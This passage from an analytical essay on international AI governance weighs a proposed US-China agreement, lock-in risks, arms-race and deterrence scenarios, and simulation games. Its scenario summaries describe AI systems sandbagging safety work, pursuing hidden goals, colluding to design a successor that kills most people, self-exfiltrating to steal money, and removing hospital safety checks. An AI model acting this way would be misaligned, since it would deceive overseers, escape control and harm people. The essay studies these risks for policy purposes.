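The economist Maxwell Tabarrok, whose criticism Zvi discusses, asks what researchers could have learned about the safety of today's models if they had paused in 2023. He thinks companies will keep making AI safer because customers want products they can control. Larsen replies that the plan is to pause only after building AI as capable as top experts, so researchers could study powerful systems instead of guessing about them. This answers the question about 2023 but not Tabarrok's larger point, that governments should not take on so much power without a clear idea of the risk and the solution.

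The plan looks worst if superintelligence isn't coming soon, since people would then accept heavy restrictions to avoid a distant danger. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure whether it is coming soon. He suggests that sceptics and people who are worried agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and consider a slowdown only if enough of them appear. Both groups could sign, since the sceptics would expect no signs to appear and the worried would expect several. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because companies and governments have ignored supposed red lines before.

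### Who would stay in charge

If the deal holds and the research succeeds, effective control of AI would create its own danger, because the people or values in charge might stay in charge permanently.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This "singleton" could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could end arms races, since it would have no rivals. But if it went bad, so would all of civilisation, and no foreign country would remain to shelter refugees or show that another system worked better.

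Past tyrannies have changed or fallen when dictators died, their successors wanted different things, or soldiers refused orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. Digital systems can store a detailed set of goals in many places and correct errors by comparing the copies. Loyal AI could also replace the officials and soldiers who might rebel. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution that used AI in these ways and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goals for millions of years. They argue only that this is possible, and they assume that people can make AI loyal.

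Plan A would not create a singleton at first, because two governments with opposed political systems would have to agree and either could end the arrangement. The handover around 2040 would come much closer to creating one. Aligned AIs would let people run everyday policy but would stop anyone who tried to seize power or start a nuclear war. An AI that blocked every illegal seizure of power would stop a popular uprising against a dictator as well as a military coup.

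Differences in national values might provide some protection here. Astral Codex Ten predicts that each country will give its AIs its own values, or let companies and individuals choose them, and that the AIs will bargain over any conflicts. Neither the United States nor China would let the other set one moral code for the world, so the more likely result is several sets of values, each locked in within its own borders. That would be better than a single global tyranny, but it would do little for people who disagreed with their own government.

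A commenter on the essay about the deal argues, more cynically, that any plan to spread power has a similar version that keeps it for the people carrying it out, and that they have good reason to choose that version. The United States and China could keep the inspections and drop the protections for everyone else. Kokotajlo replies that the alternatives are worse, because at present a few companies could end up controlling vast numbers of AIs that nobody else can examine. The comparison with a race is fair, but the two governments would still be tempted to drop those protections.

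### Testing the safeguards

One safeguard is to have no world regulator. In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others check the results, so nobody could capture the whole system by taking over one office. Published training methods would also help courts and legislatures notice an AI with a hidden loyalty to its owner.

But governments would mostly be checking whether their rivals were keeping the deal, and a government could keep the deal while spying on its own citizens. According to the essay on the deal, the plan guarantees that no records are kept on 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, compared with up to 100 billion without that guarantee, a ratio of one to a million. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so negotiators could fix this weakness.

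A narrow mandate would help too. An agency that could only forbid training runs above a certain size would have no authority over what people say or how they vote. Plan A shows how such a mandate might grow. It begins with chips and goes on to cover robots, industrial zones and the rate of economic growth, with a plausible safety reason for each step. A treaty could require national parliaments to approve every extension, although this would slow the response to a new danger.

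An expiry date forces governments to renew their consent, but they can also use the renewal to make a temporary arrangement permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Expiry is also risky, because if the treaty lapsed when the world had 100 times as many chips, the race could resume at an especially dangerous time. A safer clause would keep the chip restrictions in force for a time after the agency's other powers ended.

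The right to leave is harder to preserve. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea did. In Plan A, a country that left could lose its newest data centres and much of its industry. The threat of that loss discourages cheating, but it also traps a member that objects to how the others are using their power. A small country that relied on foreign chips and models could hardly leave.

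Buterin distinguishes a "pause button" that shuts down everyone's AI, including its owner's, from one that shuts down other people's AI but not its owner's. The second would be a much better tool for ruling the world. Plan A is closer to the first, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

All four safeguards work only if people can still enforce them. A parliament can refuse to renew a treaty only if the agency, or the AIs that protect it, will accept the refusal. The strongest protection against lock-in would therefore be to delay the 2040 handover until the AIs had shown that they would let people change the terms, including those of the handover itself.

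## If no agreement is reached

If governments never agree on shared control, at least three things could happen. They could race with no common limits, settle into blocs with incompatible rules, or keep an uneasy peace by threatening to sabotage one another. These outcomes can overlap, and researchers have described detailed scenarios for all three.

### An open race

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of an AI race. It has two endings. In the race ending, American companies own 70% of the world's AI computing power by August 2027 and China has 10%. China is interested in arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

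In September a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks much more than honesty, and it has developed goals of its own. OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 does some safety work better when they add random noise to its calculations, which suggests it may have been holding back on purpose. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

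By November, China's leader is afraid that American AI could bring down his government, and his scientists have convinced him that AI might escape human control. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

In 2028, each country's AI persuades its generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm. In 2029, they agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor meant to help both nations flourish. But the two AIs secretly design it to serve their own goals, and in mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

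Until then, human welfare improves enormously. In the story, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people whose jobs have disappeared receive a generous income, so no one could tell from living standards what is coming. Security seems to improve too. International monitors watch the Americans replace the old AI on their chips, but the monitors cannot find out what goals the new one has. If the governments had reached an agreement in 2027, they would have had much weaker AIs to deal with.

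AI 2027 shows how a race could end in catastrophe, but not how likely that is. The catastrophe depends on training that gives AI systems hostile goals and on tests that fail to prove the systems have them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, acknowledges that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have. It also wrote a second ending, from the same starting point, in which humans stay in control.

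### How the early forecasts have held up

The early part of the story is easier to check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the group had predicted, and that most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. The last row of the table compares a forecast for 2026 with the estimates of chips and models described earlier.

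| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value in October |
| Other companies are 3 to 9 months behind the American leader | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
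| In mid-2026, China has about 12% of AI computing power and is about six months behind | Estimates range from 5% to 15%, and from four to nine months |

At 65% of the original pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved these dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

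The AI Futures Project has since shortened its timelines again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November 2026 the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

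These results are some reason to take the story's schedule seriously. They are much weaker evidence for its ending, because we can't predict from revenue and test scores whether a future AI will deceive its makers or whether a president will refuse a pause. Diplomacy has also gone a little better than in the story. The United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, almost a year before China's approaches fail in the story.

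The narrow gap between American companies may be bad news, since companies tend to cut more corners when a rival is close behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story so that OpenBrain has two American competitors, each a month behind. This time the American government has Agent-4 and a competitor's AI test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

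China's experts doubt the American findings. Their own AI, which is secretly working with a stolen copy of Agent-4, encourages the idea that Washington shut the system down because it wouldn't serve American ambitions. The dispute shifts from the software to American motives. Agent-4 then offers its services to dozens of other governments, many of which fear the United States will leave them behind. A country that had a treaty with the United States and its own access to advanced AI would have less reason to accept the offer.

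### Rival blocs

Governments could also regulate AI strictly at home, or with their allies, without a global agreement. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In one ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", an American company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, and a research group breaks its built-in safeguards within months.

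In this scenario, criminals use the altered models to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The big powers often ignore attacks on rival countries. The United States, the European Union and China eventually agree to pass matching laws against publishing the largest models, but only after the attacks have done damage and nobody can recall the copies.

The poorest countries might lose most from a division into blocs. Economists have estimated the cost of splitting world trade, though not of incompatible AI rules specifically. In a 2022 paper published by the World Trade Organization, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modeled a world divided into an eastern and a western bloc. Companies in the model learn from the foreign parts and machines they buy, so a country that trades less picks up fewer ideas. The split reduces welfare by as much as 12% in some regions, with the largest losses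 in poorer ones. The losses are much smaller when the model leaves out this spread of ideas.

Staff at the International Monetary Fund reported in 2023 that divided trade could cost between 0.2% and 7% of world output, depending on how severe the division was and how easily economies adjusted. If technology were divided too, some countries could lose 8 to 12% of their output. For a country that normally grows by 4% a year, a 12% loss equals about three years of growth.

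Incompatible AI rules would presumably cost less than a general break in trade. A Kenyan software company might have to build one version of its product for each bloc, but Kenya could still import medicines and machinery from both. The cost would be much higher if AI became the main source of growth and one bloc denied it to outsiders. At illustrative growth rates of 6% a year for countries with the best systems and 3% for a country without them, the excluded country would be 25% poorer after ten years than if it had kept up.

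Uneven access is also the main concern in "Precarious Precipice", a scenario for 2030 in *AI National Security Scenarios*. Cass-Beggs and da Mota prepared it for a workshop of about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa in March 2025. In the scenario, AI does many jobs better than people but still lacks a few important abilities. Average growth is very high, and countries that are quick to adopt AI overtake others in wealth and military power.

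Adopting AI too quickly is also dangerous. Some countries in the scenario suffer local disasters after putting unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure. People also begin to lose their role in economic and political decisions. A government might prefer a moderate pace, but it can't safely choose one if its competitors go faster. This would be a problem even if nobody were trying to build superintelligence.

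Poor countries might benefit somewhat from a divided world, since rival blocs may compete to offer them chips and models. But they would have no general claim on the profits from AI. In "Licensed Utopia", one of the hopeful endings by Özcan and colleagues, a treaty taxes AI companies at 25% and shares the money according to population and development needs. Separate blocs would have little reason to share money this way with non-members.

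### Peace by threat of sabotage

Some people think rivals could restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They write that a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face "preventive sabotage by rivals" (quoted in Cass-Beggs and da Mota).

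If the United States began a project that could give it permanent military superiority, China would have reason to stop it, since China would be in danger whether the project succeeded or ran out of control. China could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on the power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If American leaders expected this, they might not start the project. China's leaders would face the same threat if they began a similar project, so the two countries could hold back without sharing any values.

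The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will launch a nuclear attack if it expects to be destroyed in return. A simple calculation shows an important difference. Let G be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, S what it loses if rivals sabotage the bid, and q the chance that they detect and stop it in time. If holding back is worth 0, the state is better off holding back when

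q > G / (G + S)

A country whose project is sabotaged may lose only a few data centres and some time, while one whose project succeeds might gain control of the world. If the gain is nine times the loss, rivals need to stop more than 90% of attempts to deter them; if the two are equal, they need to stop more than half. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's country, a loss so large that even a small chance of it might deter an attack.

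Countries could find it difficult to detect a rival's dangerous AI progress. A satellite can photograph a new data centre, but in *AI 2027* the most dangerous progress comes from AIs doing research inside existing ones. One of these AIs, Agent-4, does a year's worth of research on better algorithms every week. A country that waited to see a new building or a sudden increase in electricity use would react too late.

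It is also unclear what counts as a bid for dominance. A government could advance in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. A rival may also act on a false alarm, since ordinary commercial research can look much like the start of a military project.

Threatening something worse than a ruined training run could make deterrence work despite imperfect detection, but a missile attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend considering agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation. These would require some cooperation, so stable deterrence may need the beginnings of a treaty.

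In "Arms Race", another scenario by Özcan and colleagues, sabotage achieves very little. In February 2028 an American cyberattack disables much of the power supply at China's main AI site and delays work there by a month. China attacks power grids near American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage. With China now losing the race, its president proposes a pause in military AI and links it to Chinese action towards Taiwan. The United States refuses because it can't verify compliance.

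The story then branches. In "Hot War", China invades Taiwan, and automated command systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds. After Chinese missiles hit American data centres, the US government warns that it will treat any further attack on them as a nuclear first strike. In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, but the two governments then back down and pause some military AI.

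In "Multipolar World", governments keep the peace by restricting even commercial AI, because developers have learned to improve models through work that looks the same as ordinary customer use. Markets fall as a result. European and neutral auditors watch data centres and chip factories, but both powers suspect each other of having hidden sites. The EU argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand and gets its own advanced AI. The world settles into three blocs, whose best hope is to avoid war for two more years while engineers replace existing chips with tamper-proof ones.

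Özcan and colleagues' endings begin from the same situation, so they don't show which is more likely, but they illustrate how much might depend on a few decisions during a crisis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota reach a similar result in "Hypercompetition", where the United States and China each control a superintelligence. Neither country is confident of defeating the other without serious damage to itself, which might keep the peace. But a miscalculation could start a catastrophic war, especially before the balance between them has settled. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also doubt that people could control such systems at all, and deterrence depends on that control.

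### Evidence from games and forecasts

Governments have never negotiated over superintelligence, so some researchers observe people role-playing the decisions involved. In Intelligence Rising, a game for present and future decision-makers, teams act as governments and leading AI companies. They choose what to research, how much to spend on safety, and whether to cooperate, spy or attack.

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 simulation games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). International agreements and challenges to their strength both came up repeatedly. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

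This is weak evidence about real governments. The lessons come from the experience of the people who ran the games rather than from a controlled experiment, so they don't give a reliable rate of cooperation. Even if a careful count had shown that half of 43 games ended in a treaty, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, and that assumes independent games with randomly chosen players.

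The results also depend on the rules. If the designers believe that neglecting safety leads to disaster, they will probably write a game in which it does. Players can also accept a risky treaty without facing an angry legislature, or start a war without anyone dying. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked than for estimating probabilities. The AI Futures Project used about 25 similar exercises to develop its story, so the story and the games are not fully independent evidence.

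A more direct approach would be to ask forecasters how likely catastrophe is if the main powers agree on limits, and how likely it is if they don't. No published survey or forecasting tournament appears to have done this for an agreement between the United States and China. The closest is Kokotajlo's estimate of roughly 15% under Plan A, but that is one person's judgement of one plan, and he has a stake in it.

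Even a good pair of forecasts would be easy to misread, because governments are more likely to agree when AI looks dangerous. Suppose it is equally likely that advanced AI will turn out to be hard or easy to control, and that an agreement would halve the risk in either case:

| | Risk without an agreement | Risk with an agreement | Chance that governments agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 40% | 20% | 60% |
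| AI is easy to control | 4% | 2% | 10% |

With these invented numbers, catastrophe happens in about 17% of the futures with an agreement and 15% of those without one. Someone who compared them might conclude that agreements are harmful. To avoid this mistake, forecasters would have to estimate how much an agreement would change the risk in otherwise similar circumstances.

### The case for living without an agreement

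Failure to reach an agreement could be tolerable if AI progress slowed by itself. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes this in a benign ending called "A Bright Winter". The largest training run yet brings only modest improvements, investors lose interest, prices stay low and people have time to adapt. Governments cooperate only lightly, mainly on biological security, but that is enough because the feared weapons never become possible. AI progress in 2026 has shown little sign of slowing like this.

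One argument for separate national rules while AI keeps improving is that governments don't yet know which rules work, so a single world rule could spread a mistake to every country. If Europe requires tests before release, the United States relies on companies, and China licenses public services, other countries can compare the results and copy the best system.

This argument is strong for harms that stay within one country, such as a biased welfare system. It is much weaker for an engineered virus, because people in every bloc would suffer from the worst experiment. As an illustration, suppose that each of three blocs has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is

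1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

A single authority with a 1% annual risk would face about a 10% chance over the same period. Three blocs would do as well only if learning from one another cut each bloc's annual risk by about two-thirds. They might manage that if they shared their findings, but rivals often keep failures secret.

The best reason to prefer no agreement to a badly designed one is probably that, without a world authority, nobody can impose one set of values on everyone. People who disliked their own government's AI rules might at least be able to move, and one country's mistakes would not bind the rest.

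However, an open race could also produce a world authority. In "Hyperpower", Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how a company or government that reaches superintelligence first could use it to hold back every competitor and then make its own values permanent. They suggest that the most reliable check might be an international body whose members have enough military power to retaliate if one of them tried to take over. On this view, states could use an agreement to prevent the concentration of power that a race might cause.

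Supporters of rapid progress also argue that people could die because of a long delay. But governments and companies in a race may keep their best systems for themselves. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 and Agent-3 from the public for months while it uses them for research. In "Arms Race", public releases become rare after the military takes an interest. A patient might therefore wait longer for a new drug during a secret race than under an agreement that allowed medical uses.

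Finally, national law and company practice might limit the worst dangers. In the story with three American companies, the president shuts Agent-4 down without waiting for China. Congress also passes a law requiring companies to hand over their models for testing, after an AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Governments can act on their own after an accident, and voters may insist that they do.

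The same story shows two limits to national action. First, Chinese hackers have already copied Agent-4 by the time the president acts. Second, a company called Elaris falls behind because it at first avoids a faster kind of AI reasoning that people cannot read. It adopts the method after new safety research makes it seem acceptable. The government eventually rewards Elaris's caution with most of OpenBrain's computing power, but a company can't count on such a reward. The Centre for Future Generations notes that market pressure and rivalry between countries encourage superficial safety measures.

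A limited agreement can even hold back safety research. In the scenario that leads to "Unstable Pause", an AI called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. The United States and China later ban the public release of more capable models but let companies keep developing them in private. Outside scientists can no longer study the newest systems, and safety research falls behind. In 2031 the American president approves a one-year trial of AI researchers in secure government data centres, and China does the same within days.

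"Licensed Utopia" starts from the same ban but ends well because researchers invent a way to detect when an AI is being deceptive. The two scenarios end differently mostly because of luck in research. This supports the view that technical work matters more than diplomacy, though an agreement can affect how much time researchers have and which systems they may examine.

### When values are to blame

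Rivalry causes more of the failures in these stories than differences in values do. The table lists what goes wrong in each.

| What fails | Main reason | Kind of obstacle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States rejects a pause in 2027 | It is winning, and the evidence of danger is disputed | Interests and facts | AI Futures Project |
| China doubts an American warning about Agent-4 | It suspects American motives | Trust and facts | AI Futures Project |
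| The United States rejects a pause in 2028 | It cannot verify compliance | Trust | Özcan and colleagues |
| Both powers loosen a partial ban in 2031 | Each wants a scientific advantage | Interests | Özcan and colleagues |
| Five companies with superintelligence compete for dominance | Their leaders have irreconcilable aims, and some hold extreme views | Values and interests | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |

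We can test whether different values are responsible for a dispute by imagining the same dispute between parties that share them. OpenBrain and its American competitors operate under the same laws and presumably hold many of the same beliefs, but they race anyway. Similar political systems are not enough to produce cooperation between governments either. In the scenario with Nova, Britain proposes that democracies fund security research together, and the other governments broadly agree but make no firm commitments, partly because relations between the United States and the EU have deteriorated.

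As in the earlier calculations for unequal rivals, values matter mainly because they affect how bad losing would be. The Chinese leader in *AI 2027* fears regime change, and American officials fear Chinese control over the future. These fears make the race harder to stop, though the immediate reason for refusing a pause is that one side is ahead.

Taiwan is the clearest case in which better inspection technology would not be enough to secure an agreement. In "Arms Race", China offers to pause military AI but attaches a demand about the island. Perfect inspections would resolve American concerns about cheating, but Washington would still have to decide whether to abandon Taiwan in return for a safer AI race. Beijing regards the island as part of China, while many Americans believe its people should choose their own government. Negotiators would have a better chance if they handled the two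 issues separately, but China might then lose its main reason for offering the pause.
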